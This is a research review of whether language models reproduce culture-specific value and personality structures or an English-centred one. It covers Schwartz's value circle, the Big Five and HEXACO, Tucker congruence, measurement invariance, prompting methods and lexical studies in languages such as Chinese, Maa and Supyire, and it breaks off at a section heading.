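# Do Language Models Reproduce Local Value and Personality Structures, or One English-Centred Structure?

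## What a value hierarchy is and how two of them are compared

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how people differ in their values and personalities, and the answers form patterns. For example, most people rate caring for those close to them above having power over others, and people who prize independence tend to put less weight on following rules. Some of these patterns recur in nearly every country studied, while others vary with language and culture. "Value hierarchy" is a loose name for several of these patterns.

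Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fill in the same questionnaires. Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak point out in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) that the models' training text is mostly English. If a model answers a values questionnaire in Korean, or in the role of a Korean adult, the pattern in its answers may resemble that of Koreans, that of Americans, or neither. The result depends partly on which pattern is compared, because a model can get one right and another wrong.

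### Level, priority order and structure

The average level of a value is its mean score in a group. The priority order ranks values by those means, from most to least important, and is what Schwartz and Bardi (2001) mean by a hierarchy in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*. Structure is the pattern of correlations across people, meaning which values rise and fall together from one person to the next. "Hierarchy" also commonly means an arrangement of narrow values or traits under broad ones. This arrangement is based on structure, because psychologists put two narrow traits under the same broad trait when people who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

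An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Two groups of four people rate three values from 1 to 6.

| Person | Group A: caring, independence, tradition | Group B: caring, independence, tradition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 5, 2 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 2 | 4, 5, 4 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 4 | 6, 3, 2 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Mean | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |

Groups A and B both rank caring first, independence second and tradition third, and their averages are the same. But in group A, the more a person values independence, the less they value tradition (a correlation of −1), while in group B the two rise together (a correlation of +1). Comparing only the rankings would miss this difference.

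If the members of a group C gave group A's answers minus one point on every question, group C would have the same priority order and structure as group A, at a lower level. Its members might care less about everything, or they might just avoid the top of the scale. Value researchers usually remove such differences by centring, which means subtracting each person's average from all of that person's scores. After centring, groups A and C are indistinguishable. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) centres language models' answers in the same way before ranking them.

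Centring creates some negative correlations through arithmetic alone. A person's centred scores must add up to zero, so a high score on one value forces a lower score elsewhere. With 19 equally variable values this effect is small, about −.06 per correlation on average, but with three or four values it is large.

### The models of values and personality

Most of the research on values uses a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It arranges ten basic values in a circle, on which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Defying an authority, for instance, expresses both self-direction and stimulation (the wish for excitement and novelty) but goes against conformity. If people settle such conflicts fairly consistently, neighbouring values should correlate positively across people and opposite values negatively. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*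 (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. It treats the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, so the number of values is partly a matter of convenience. The questionnaire for the 19 values, now known in revised form as the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it important to look after those close to them, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like themselves.

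The 19 values also combine into four higher-order values, which form two opposed pairs. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Self-enhancement (achievement, power) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence toward one's own circle, and universalism, a concern for all people and for nature). A few values fall on the borders between these groups. Schwartz and colleagues place hedonism between openness and self-enhancement, and humility between conservation and self-transcendence. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, which uses the Polish PVQ-RR, scores hedonism under openness and humility under conservation. Studies that group these values differently can therefore report somewhat different higher-order scores from the same answers.

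The best-known model of personality is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism) and openness, sometimes called intellect. It assumes that everyday vocabulary has words for the most important differences between people. Researchers took trait adjectives from the dictionary, had people rate themselves or others on them, and looked for adjectives whose ratings correlated. According to *Construct and criterion validity of the HEXACO Medium School Inventory Extended (MSI-E)*, the early studies that repeatedly found these five factors used English adjectives. Those studies therefore don't show whether other languages yield the same five.

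HEXACO, the main rival to the Big Five, has six factors. Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton built it on similar studies in several languages. Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are much the same as in the Big Five. According to *Connectedness to Nature and to Humanity* (Lee, Ashton and colleagues, 2015), the other two Big Five factors are redrawn as emotionality and a different version of agreeableness, and honesty-humility has no direct Big Five counterpart. For example, a short temper marks low agreeableness in HEXACO, whereas sentimental attachment to others belongs to emotionality. *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, by Lee and Ashton, nests four narrow traits under each factor; those under honesty-humility are sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty.

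### From answers to a structure

To recover a structure, a researcher starts with a table that has one row per respondent and one column per item or value, then computes the correlation between every pair of columns. The 19 Schwartz values give 171 correlations, which are too many to take in by eye, so the researcher then condenses them.

Factor analysis condenses the correlations between items into a few underlying dimensions, called factors. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing and lively, one factor can account for all three correlations. Each item has a loading on each factor, a number showing how strongly the two are related. With a single factor, the loading is the correlation between the item and the factor. Researchers interpret and name a factor by looking at which items load highly on it. They also have to judge how many factors to keep.

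Multidimensional scaling, or MDS, turns the correlations into distances instead. One simple way is to subtract each correlation from 1, so that two values with a correlation of .6 should lie .4 apart and two with a correlation of −.4 should lie 1.4 apart. A computer then arranges points on a flat map to match all these distances as closely as possible. This suits Schwartz's theory, which is about the order of values around a circle, not separate clumps. Negative correlations push conformity and self-direction to opposite sides of the map, which is why Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) put so much weight on them in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*.

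### Comparing two structures

Two MDS maps can contain the same information and still look different. Only the distances between points are meaningful, so one map may be upside down relative to the other, or shifted, or larger. Procrustes rotation corrects for this by sliding, turning and scaling one map until its points lie as near as possible to the matching points on the other. The misfit is the sum of the remaining squared distances, so 0 is a perfect match. When Rozen and colleagues fitted maps from Google's Gemini Pro to a human map, the misfit was 0.11 under one way of prompting the model and 0.71 under another. Because the procedure finds the best possible fit, even unrelated maps will come out somewhat alike, so a misfit score is more informative when compared with a score for random data.

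For factors, the usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient. It takes the loadings of the same items on a factor from one sample (x) and on a factor from the other (y):

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

Suppose three items load .8, .7 and .1 on a factor in one country, and .7, .2 and .7 on the supposedly matching factor in another. The products of each item's two loadings are .56, .14 and .07, which add up to .77. The squared loadings add up to 1.14 for the first country and 1.02 for the second. The square root of 1.14 × 1.02 is about 1.08, and .77 divided by 1.08 is about .71.

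A coefficient of .85 to .94 usually counts as fair similarity, and at .95 or above the two factors count as the same. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, report general agreement that anything below .80 means the factors differ. So at .71 the two factors do not match, because the factor rests on items one and two in the first country and on items one and three in the second. If item one were about helping friends, item two about trying new things and item three about obeying one's elders, the two factors would need different names.

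The coefficient can also overstate how similar two sets of loadings are. It is like an ordinary correlation, but it doesn't subtract each set's average first, so it is high whenever most loadings are positive. The ordinary correlation between the two sets above is about −.38. Lovik and colleagues cite an older example in which no reordering of a set of positive loadings had a congruence below .67 with the original. A model that scores .70 against human data may therefore have matched little more than the shared sign of the loadings.

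A low coefficient can also be misleading. Lovik and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping subsamples from one Big Five survey in Flanders and factor-analysed each. In 449 of them, the five factors came out in a different order than in the first, so a researcher who matched factors by position would often have compared different traits. Even among correctly matched factors, some coefficients fell as low as .47. Because these differences arose within one population answering one questionnaire, there is reason to check how well two human samples from the same country agree before attributing a low coefficient to the model.

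Some researchers skip the condensing and compare two correlation matrices directly, as in the self-correlation distance used on World Values Survey answers.

### Measurement invariance

All of this takes for granted that a questionnaire works in the same way in both groups, which may not be true. Suppose Koreans give lower answers than Americans to an item about speaking up in meetings. They might be less extraverted. Or equally extraverted people might give lower answers to that item in Korea, where speaking up in a meeting may mean something different. Measurement invariance is the condition that rules out the second explanation, and researchers test it in steps. They model each answer as

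y = v + λf + ε

where f is the person's position on the factor, λ is the item's loading, ε is error, and v is the intercept, meaning the expected answer from someone at the average of the factor. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, set out three levels:

- Configural invariance: the same items belong to the same factors in both groups, but the loadings and intercepts may differ.
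- Metric invariance: the loadings are equal as well. A one-unit step on the factor then means the same thing in both groups, and researchers can compare how factors relate to each other.
- Scalar invariance: the intercepts are equal too. Only now can researchers compare averages.

Researchers fit the model once for each level and check whether the added constraints make the fit noticeably worse. The last level is hard to reach. Zercher and colleagues tested one value, universalism, in 15 European countries over six survey rounds, for a total of 90 groups and 173,071 respondents. They could compare the averages of only 37 groups under the standard test, and of 73 under a more lenient version that tolerates small differences in loadings and intercepts. Similarly, *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that a 21-item values questionnaire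 reached metric but not scalar invariance across countries.

Checking whether a language model's average for Koreans matches the real one is the easiest comparison to run, but it requires the strictest condition. Comparing structures requires less, and the first two steps of invariance testing themselves test whether structures agree. These tests need enough items, however. Niszczota and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which has two items per trait, and they note that this rules out the usual invariance tests.

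### Turning one model into many respondents

A model that fills in the PVQ-RR once produces 57 numbers. These give levels and a priority order, but no structure in the sense used here, because a correlation needs variation across respondents and there is only one. Every study of structure therefore has to create a sample of respondents, and how it does so affects what it finds.

The simplest way to get many answers from one model is to give it the same questionnaire repeatedly. Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Rozen and colleagues gave the questionnaire to each of six models 300 times per type of prompt, at temperature 0 and again at 0.7. With only the standard instructions, the answers tended either to vary very little or to be inconsistent between items about the same value. In some runs of Google's Gemma 2 27B, certain values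 had exactly the same score every time. Calculating a correlation requires dividing by the standard deviation, which was zero for those values, so their correlations could not be computed. Repetition also makes a sample seem larger than it is. Niszczota and colleagues collected 1,000 answers per condition and acknowledge that treating them as independent is a charitable assumption. A thousand runs can give a very precise estimate of one model's average, but they are not equivalent to questioning a thousand people.

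Most studies vary the model's answers by telling it to answer as a person of a certain age and occupation, or under a certain name. The answers then differ mostly along lines that the researchers chose. In one of the prompts they tried, Rozen and colleagues told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, such as protecting nature or obeying rules, and changed the value between runs. Correlations from such a sample show which other values the model raises or lowers when told to hold one. They do not show that the model can reproduce how values are distributed among real people, since the researchers supplied the distribution.

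Researchers can also treat different models as different respondents, as in a Lithuanian workplace survey of 37 models. The responses then vary because companies built and trained the models differently.

Researchers can also do without answers. A model represents each word or sentence as a long list of numbers, and researchers can correlate two words across those numbers instead of across people. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, did this with English trait adjectives, and Pellert and colleagues did it with the items of the PVQ-RR. The rest of the analysis stays the same, but a correlation now shows that the model represents "kind" and "patient" in similar ways, not that kind people tend to be patient. Cutler and Condon do not consider this a defect, because the idea behind the Big Five is that vocabulary and people have the same structure. Someone who doubts that idea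 will see these results as facts about language alone.

### Language prompts and persona prompts

Researchers can try to elicit Korean response patterns from a model in two ways. A language prompt gives the questionnaire in Korean without saying who is answering. A persona prompt tells the model, in any language, to answer as a Korean. The language prompt is closer to how a Korean user would normally use the model, and it tests whether Korean text alone elicits those patterns. The persona prompt tests what the model has learned about Koreans, which could come largely from English text written by outsiders.

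Many studies combine a persona with a choice of prompt language, and separating their effects takes careful design. Niszczota and colleagues told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to play an adult from either the United States or South Korea, and gave each persona the inventory in both English and Korean. This shows how language affects the answers for a given persona. But every run had a persona, so the experiment cannot show the effect of Korean alone.

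*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares models' answers under four conditions: English alone, the local language alone, English with a stated country, and the local language with a stated country. It examines individualism, roughly how far people put their own goals above those of their group. Answers were more collectivist in the other three conditions than in English alone, but language and country did not always shift them in the same direction. When the country was already stated, switching to the local language made the answers of Anthropic's Claude even more collectivist. The local language seemed to make the answers of Google's Gemini emphasize autonomy more. Researchers who used only one type of prompt, or only one model, could have reached either conclusion about the effect of language.

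Prompt language and persona can also interact, and adding up their separate effects would miss this. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) varied the two separately for American and Chinese models. On World Values Survey questions, the models seemed to take on a persona better when prompted in the language of that persona's country.

### What each answer would look like in data

To find out whether a model reproduces the Korean structure, a researcher needs answers from real Koreans, answers from real Americans, and a sample of answers from the model prompted in Korean or as Koreans. Suppose that on some factor the two human groups have a congruence of .80 with each other. The possible outcomes might then look like this, again with invented figures:

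| Outcome | Congruence with Koreans | Congruence with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the local structure | .93 | .80 |
| Imposing an English-centred structure | .80 | .93 |
| Showing neither | .55 | .58 |

If the model imposes the same structure whatever the prompt, its Korean and English samples should also resemble each other much more closely than real Koreans resemble real Americans. The "neither" outcome covers several failures. The answers may not vary at all, items about the same trait may not correlate, or the model may show a clear structure that matches no recorded human group. A model that rates every pleasant-sounding item high and every unpleasant one low would show this last kind of structure, with one factor for being a good person.

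The same outcomes are easier to picture for average levels. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) had a model called JEV answer as Americans, as Saudis and without a persona, then drew a line from the average American persona (0) to the average Saudi one (1). Without a persona, JEV's answers fell at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. The default stayed near the American end in both languages, which is what imposing looks like for levels. However, the ends of the line come from JEV's portrayals of Americans and Saudis, not from real people's answers. The default answers were also distinct from both sets of personas, which a position on a single line cannot show.

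A model may also fall in different rows of the table for different senses of hierarchy. GPT-4's simulated Koreans scored lower than its simulated Americans on the traits where real Koreans do, so it partly reproduced the local pattern of trait levels. But items meant to measure the same trait correlated less strongly with each other than they do in people, so its trait structure seems to match neither the local one nor the English-centred one.

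The choice of human data matters just as much. Rozen and colleagues compared their models with pooled answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. That comparison can sensibly test whether a model's values are human-like, but it cannot show whether they are Korean or American. That requires local samples, such as the 9,590 Chinese respondents who completed the PVQ-RR in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Local samples help only for the parts of the structure that differ between human groups. If Korean and American factors had a congruence of .97, a model that matched one would match the other, and no experiment could tell whether it was reproducing the local structure or imposing an English-centred one.

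## Five, six or fewer personality factors: what human languages show

To judge whether a language model reproduces a local personality structure, researchers need to know where local structures differ. Most of what they know comes from lexical studies, which look for factors in ratings on a language's own trait words, as the early Big Five studies did in English. Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019) point out in *Personality Structure in East and West Africa* that people can have a trait their language has no word for, and that the missing word shows only that they rarely discuss it.

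### From a dictionary to a set of factors

*The Factor Structure of Chinese Personality Terms* (Zhou, Saucier and colleagues, 2009) shows how these studies are done. Three native speakers searched a dictionary of 65,000 entries and found 3,159 words that could describe a person, leaving out words that apply to everyone ("human") or that name an origin or a job. Ten students then rated how often people use each word to describe someone, and the researchers kept the 413 most common. University students in Shanghai and Guangzhou rated either themselves or an acquaintance on all 413 words, producing 902 usable sets of ratings for the factor analysis.

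Lexical researchers usually ipsatize the ratings first, which means giving every respondent the same average and the same spread. The centring that value researchers use equalizes only the average. Ipsatizing removes the effect of habits such as agreeing with everything or sticking to the ends of the scale, but it can also remove real differences between people. English has far more words for distress than for its absence, so an unhappy person who answers honestly will have a higher average than a calm one, and ipsatizing erases that difference. Zhou and colleagues therefore analysed their data with and without ipsatizing.

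Researchers who translate a questionnaire skip the search for local words. They use items already known to form five factors, usually in English. If the five factors reappear in Chinese, Chinese respondents answer those items coherently. But the questionnaire has no items about anything else that Chinese speakers distinguish, so it can't reveal a sixth factor or a different set of five. Saucier, Thalmayer and colleagues (2014), in *A Basic Bivariate Structure of Personality Attributes Evident Across Nine Languages*, say that translation in effect forces the first language's structure on the others.

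But starting from local words makes languages harder to compare. Tucker's congruence requires the same items in both samples, so word lists in different languages have to be matched by translation first. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (Saucier, 2009) describes a comparison of 13 lexical studies in which typically only about 30% of the words in one study had a counterpart in another. Some of the disagreement between languages will therefore come from imperfect translation.

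### Five factors or six

The English studies behind the Big Five include those by Lewis Goldberg (1990) and by Saucier and Goldberg (1996). Zhou and colleagues counted 15 languages with lexical studies by 2009, and researchers had readily found the Big Five in seven of them: English, Dutch, German, Polish, Czech, Croatian and Turkish. In Hungarian and Italian, agreeableness split into two factors, and none of the first five looked like intellect. Agreeableness also split in Korean and French.

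Even within Europe, some of the five factors have more support than others. In *The Substantive Nature Of Psycholexical Personality Factors* (2002), Peabody and De Raad sorted the words from six European studies by meaning and found good support for conscientiousness. Extraversion and agreeableness often split in two, while emotional stability and intellect often failed to form a coherent factor. In *Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (2005), they suggested that these problems are connected, because a researcher who insists on five factors when the data contain only three large ones has to split at least one of them to get the other two.

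Michael Ashton and colleagues (2004) instead extracted six factors. They compared eight studies in seven languages (Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish) and found similar factors in all of them. The HEXACO model is based on these six factors. The new one, honesty-humility, has words such as "honest" and "sincere" at one end and "hypocritical", "conceited" and "greedy" at the other.

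The six-factor model adds honesty-humility to the Big Five and also moves anger from emotional stability to agreeableness. Saucier (2009) measured this shift in 520 American adults. Even temper correlated .63 with Big Five emotional stability and .39 with Big Five agreeableness. For being accommodating (tolerant and easygoing, as opposed to stubborn), the correlations were .43 and .68. Both traits correlated above .70 with six-factor agreeableness. Without anger, emotional stability runs from vulnerability and sentimentality to courage and self-assurance. Honesty-humility includes some content that the Big Five places in agreeableness.

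Many of the data sets that support the Big Five also yield these six factors if the researcher extracts one more, so the German and Dutch results don't settle whether there are five factors or six. The agreement between Ashton and colleagues' seven languages doesn't settle it either, because they included only studies already known to show the six-factor pattern, and Korean was the only language from outside Europe.

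Saucier ran a harder test on eight studies in Chinese, English, Filipino, Greek, Hebrew, Spanish and Turkish, excluding none for being too deviant. Most lexical researchers drop words that are highly evaluative ("wicked"), describe passing emotions ("sad") or describe a person's effect on others ("charming"), but these studies kept them. Saucier took marker words for each model's factors and checked whether each set appeared together on a factor of its own. For the Big Five, 18% of the expected factors were missing and 25% of the marker words that appeared were on the wrong factor. For Ashton and colleagues' six-factor model, the figures were 6% and 14%, even though none of these languages had been used to develop it.

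The match was still imperfect. Saucier again found six factors common to these eight studies, but a factor of extreme badness, with words such as "cruel", "corrupt" and "evil", replaced honesty. A factor for resilience, as opposed to fear and sadness, appeared clearly in only five of the eight. Saucier also worked from solutions with seven factors. In Filipino, Greek and Spanish, the common six emerge much less well if one extracts exactly six.

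### Three factors or two

If five and six factors replicate only loosely, fewer might replicate better. De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2010), in *Only three factors of personality description are fully replicable across languages*, took 14 sets of trait ratings from 12 languages and extracted one to six factors from each. They then compared all 91 pairs of data sets on the words each pair shared. They concluded that, on average, three-factor solutions replicate across languages and larger ones do not. A later joint analysis, *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure*, pooled 7,104 people and 1,993 trait words from 11 of these projects. Its three factors are dynamism (being energetic and outgoing), affiliation (warmth and concern for others) and order (being organized and capable).

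What counts as "fully" in the 2010 title depends on the threshold chosen. According to Thalmayer and colleagues, De Raad and colleagues' criterion was an average congruence above .80, which is below the .85 that usually counts as fair similarity. Saucier and colleagues, reviewing the same comparisons, write that no structure reached a truly acceptable level and that none did better than the two-factor structure. Ashton and Lee also objected, but in defence of six factors. In a reply published the same year, De Raad, Barelds and colleagues discuss how to interpret congruence coefficients and the distinction between agreeableness and honesty. No one has a figure for the congruence that two equally good studies of the same language would reach after a round of translation. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to culture when average congruence is .75, the value Saucier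 gives for both five- and six-factor solutions.

Saucier and colleagues tested two factors without using congruence coefficients, in nine languages from eight language families: Chinese, Korean, Filipino, Turkish, Greek, Polish, Hungarian, Maa (spoken by the Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania) and Supyire (spoken in Mali). For each language they extracted two factors, listed the 50 words most typical of each, and compared the English translations. Twenty English words appeared in the lists of at least five languages, and 17 of them fell on the same factor every time. "Honest", "kind", "obedient" and "diligent" always went with one factor, which the researchers call social self-regulation, and "active", "brave" and "lively" always went with the other, dynamism.

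This is the best evidence for a personality structure that recurs almost everywhere, and Thalmayer, Mather and colleagues have since built a questionnaire on it (*The Cross-Cultural Big Two*, 2024). But two factors leave out most of what people say about each other. There is also a reason to expect structures with fewer factors to recur more often. Each extra factor accounts for less of the variation in the ratings, so it is more easily affected by both chance features of the sample and real features of the culture.

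The different numbers of factors are partly levels of a single hierarchy. When Zhou and colleagues extracted one factor from their Chinese data, it contrasted good people with bad ones. With two factors, they got versions of social self-regulation and dynamism. Conscientiousness appeared third. With four factors, social self-regulation split into unselfishness and the extreme badness that Saucier also found. From five factors on, self-ratings and ratings of acquaintances gave different results, though these became more similar again at seven.

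### Why the count depends on the method

Statistical rules for when to stop extracting factors can give very different answers. When Thalmayer and colleagues applied two common rules to their Maa ratings, one suggested two factors and the other ten. The largest number of factors they could interpret was five or nine, depending on how they rotated the solution. The number is also unsettled in English. Thalmayer and colleagues report that Saucier and Iurino (2019) found about 20 relatively independent factors when they reanalysed Goldberg's classic English data, a central part of the case for the Big Five. *Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence* raises the possibility that the number varies between societies, and that all five factors emerge only in sufficiently complex ones.

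The factors also depend on which words a study includes. Highly evaluative words turn honesty into a factor of extreme badness, and Saucier suggests that words for emotional states help to separate fear and sadness from anger. Most studies use only adjectives, which suits English better than some other languages. De Raad, Volungevičienė and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel structure of the combined English, Dutch, and Polish personality type-nouns*, report that only about 7% of the personality words in a Swahili study were adjectives, while 53% were nouns and 40% were verbs, so an adjective-only study would miss nearly all of them. Nouns can also give different factors within one language. An earlier study of English nouns such as "philosopher" and "show-off" found eight factors, including attractiveness and masculinity.

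### The languages that depart furthest

The studies of Chinese, Maa and Supyire tested imported models in much the same way. The researchers made a scale from the marker words for each factor of a model, then correlated these scales with the factors found in the local ratings. The table gives the average correlation for the best-matched pairs. The early German and English studies of the Big Five had averages above .65 or .70, so later researchers use those figures as the threshold for a successful replication.

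| Ratings | Two factors | Big Five | Six factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, of oneself | .85 | .65 | .61 |
| Chinese, of an acquaintance | .81 | .48 | .57 |
| Maa, of an acquaintance | .74 | .45 | .41 |
| Supyire, of an acquaintance | .70 | .49 | .45 |

When students described themselves, the Chinese ratings fit the Big Five about as well as the early German ones did, but the fit was much worse when they described someone else. Zhou and colleagues settled on seven local factors: extraversion, conscientiousness, unselfishness, extreme badness, emotional volatility, intellect (mixed with being outstanding), and dependency or fragility. The last runs from "delicate", "naive" and "childish" to "mature", "independent" and "calm". They suggest that it is a Chinese version of emotionality, and that dependency carries more meaning in cultures that value relying on one another.

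Chinese culture alone does not explain all of this. If it did, structures that other researchers had derived from Chinese words should have fitted the new data better than imported ones, but they hardly did. A five-factor model from Taiwan had an average correlation of .56, against .53 for the Big Five. How researchers select words and collect ratings seems to shape the factors about as much as the language does.

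Another Chinese departure comes from an inventory rather than a dictionary. The Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory, which Fanny Cheung and colleagues developed in China, includes an Interpersonal Relatedness factor covering harmony, face and mutual obligation. Researchers later recovered the inventory's structure among Chinese Americans and European Americans too. So the trait is more prominent in China but not unique to it, and the English-based inventories had left out something that English speakers also have.

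Maa and Supyire depart further from the Big Five. Most participants in both language groups could not read their language, so an interviewer asked the questions aloud and showed the answer scale as pictures of a bucket filling with water. Participants described someone they admired and then someone they admired less. Thalmayer and colleagues collected 320 descriptions from 166 Maasai, using 203 common words, many of them verbs. The best local solution for Maa had five factors, but they were not the Big Five. The first, which covers virtue and bad character, accounted for 70% of the variance. The second contrasts physical and mental weakness with well-being and leadership. A small factor appears to contrast power with youth, and a Maasai member of the research team connected it to elders' power over the young.

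In Supyire, 115 participants rated people on 208 words, and the best solution had ten factors. One of them combines boldness with a lack of agreeableness, and its most typical word describes someone who always insists on being right. North Americans tend to see extraversion as good, but Supyire speakers seem more ambivalent about it. Neither language had common words for creativity, introspection or conventionality, so most of the content of openness was absent.

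The Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, are a different kind of case because researchers gave them a translated questionnaire. In *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (2013), Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues report how 632 Tsimane adults answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Using a translated Big Five test makes finding the Big Five more likely, yet the five factors did not clearly appear. Two factors fitted the answers better, and *Personality traits across countries* identifies them as pro-sociality and industriousness.

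### The evidence from translated questionnaires

Elsewhere, translated questionnaires usually reproduce the Big Five. The NEO-PI-R, a long and widely used Big Five inventory, kept its American structure in a study of 50 cultures, according to *Personalizing Mobile Apps for Health Behavioral Change According to Personality*, though most participants were students. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a study with large, nearly representative samples from 19 countries, in which a short Big Five questionnaire reached configural and acceptable metric invariance, but not full scalar invariance. Translations of the 100-item HEXACO inventory also keep much of their structure in many languages. Based on such results, *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* classes personality structure as a near universal, a pattern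 that holds in most groups if not all.

This is compatible with most of the lexical results. People in many countries may answer items about tidiness and punctuality consistently enough to produce a conscientiousness factor, even if they would have listed different traits as important. The translated inventories show that the English-based factors are usable in many places, but not that they are the main ones there.

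The Tsimane result is harder to square with this. Defenders of the Big Five reply that respondents with little schooling may agree with whatever the interviewer reads out (acquiescence) or may not follow the items well enough to answer consistently. There is good evidence that something like this happens. In the 19-country study, the questionnaire was markedly more reliable in countries with higher educational achievement. Laajaj and colleagues (2019) found that Big Five questionnaires work less well outside rich Western countries, especially in face-to-face interviews rather than online surveys. People who answer online surveys in poorer countries are probably better educated, but they may also be closer in culture to the questionnaire's writers, so the comparison can't fully separate skill at answering from culture.

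Poor measurement may well exaggerate the differences, but it can't be the only cause. Gurven and colleagues found that the Big Five fitted no better among Tsimane who spoke Spanish or had been to school. Supyire speakers were as new to rating scales as the Maasai, but they used the whole scale much as Europeans do, and their ratings still didn't match the Big Five. The Chinese raters were students at leading universities. The researchers also ipsatized the Chinese, Maa and Supyire ratings, which should remove most acquiescence.

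The worry is more serious for Maa, where 98% of all answers were a plain "yes" or "no", and three unflattering words, including "lazy", got a "no" for every admired person. Thalmayer and colleagues think this could reflect a culture with very definite ideas of what a good person is like. It could also be a side effect of using only the most common words, which tend to be the most evaluative. They recommend repeating the study with twice as many words and at least twice as many participants.

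The choice of words does not explain the weak match between the Chinese factors and the Big Five. When Zhou and colleagues removed 51 words of kinds that most lexical researchers exclude, the average correlation with the Big Five barely changed for ratings of acquaintances (.49) and fell from .65 to .51 for self-ratings. The choice of index can matter more. When Thalmayer and colleagues rotated the Supyire factors toward each imported model, average congruence exceeded .80 for the six-factor model but remained far lower for the Big Five. Rotating toward a target always improves the match, so this is a lenient test, but it does suggest that the six-factor model fits Supyire better than the table implies.

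### Local differences that could test a model

Saucier and colleagues found social self-regulation and dynamism in all nine languages they studied, so a test of local structure has to use other patterns. The human studies contain several candidates.

| Speakers | Local pattern | English-centred pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | Agreeableness splits into two factors when researchers extract five | Agreeableness is a single factor |
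| Chinese | Quick temper and fragility belong to separate factors | Both are signs of low emotional stability |
| Chinese | Concern for one's reputation goes with selfishness and arrogance | Big Five marker words don't cover it |
| Filipino | The factor labelled conscientiousness stresses thrift and piety | Conscientiousness is about order and diligence |
| Maa | Illness and poverty go with weakness of character | Health and wealth are not personality traits |
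| Supyire | Boldness goes with stubbornness | Extraversion is separate from agreeableness |
| Tsimane | Two factors, pro-sociality and industriousness | Five factors |

A translated Big Five inventory would miss most of these differences, because it has no items on thrift or face and too few on temper to show which factor temper belongs to. Testing whether a model reproduces them requires giving it the local personality words, in the local language, and generating enough varied respondents to factor-analyse the answers.

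The evidence is also stronger for some targets than for others. The Maa and Supyire patterns each come from one small study. The factors vary even within Chinese. Between students who rated themselves and students who rated acquaintances, the congruence was .96 for unselfishness and .89 for emotional volatility, but only .77 for fragility and .68 for intellect. A model answering in Chinese that reached .75 on fragility would therefore match the human results about as well as the two groups of students match each other.

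## How far the Schwartz value circle holds across cultures

Lexical researchers start from each language's own words, whereas most cross-cultural research on values tests one theory, the Schwartz circle, in as many countries as possible. This makes data on values easier to compare between countries than data on personality, but nearly all the values data come from questionnaires written to measure that theory.

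### How Schwartz derived and tested the circle

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) derives ten values from three requirements that every society has to meet: people's biological needs, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival of groups. In this theory, values are these requirements turned into conscious goals. Hedonism, for example, comes from biological needs alone, while conformity comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others or disrupt a group. Schwartz then orders the values around a circle according to which goals conflict. Someone pursuing personal success will sometimes neglect people who need help, so achievement and benevolence are on opposite sides.

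*Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992) tested the theory in 20 countries. Respondents rated 56 single values, such as social justice or an exciting life, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz plotted these values on an MDS map and checked whether lines could divide it into ten wedge-shaped regions. A region counted as one of the ten values if at least 70% of the points in it were supposed to express that value. All ten regions appeared on the map averaged across countries, but tradition lay behind conformity, further from the centre. This contradicted an earlier version of the theory, so Schwartz revised it.

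By 1994 Schwartz had 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents, mostly schoolteachers and students. When each sample was mapped separately, all ten values had their own regions in only 29% of samples. The most common result, in 39%, was that eight values had their own regions and two shared one. Values that shared a region were usually neighbours on the circle. Conformity had its own region in 60% of samples and benevolence in 63%, but both figures rise to 100% if regions shared with a neighbour are included. The two broad oppositions were much more stable. Openness to change opposed conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94.

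Values also swapped places, and Schwartz counted how many swaps of adjacent values would restore the theoretical order in each sample. Ten samples needed none, and the median was 1.7. A random order would rarely need fewer than seven, and only one sample, of Taiwanese teachers, needed that many. Samples from Europe and other Western countries fitted better than those from the Far East and South America, but fit varied widely within regions and even within countries. The Japanese samples all needed one swap or less, while the Chinese samples ranged from 1.5 to 6. The result of comparing a model with "the Chinese structure" may therefore depend on which Chinese sample a researcher uses.

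### Nineteen values in 49 groups

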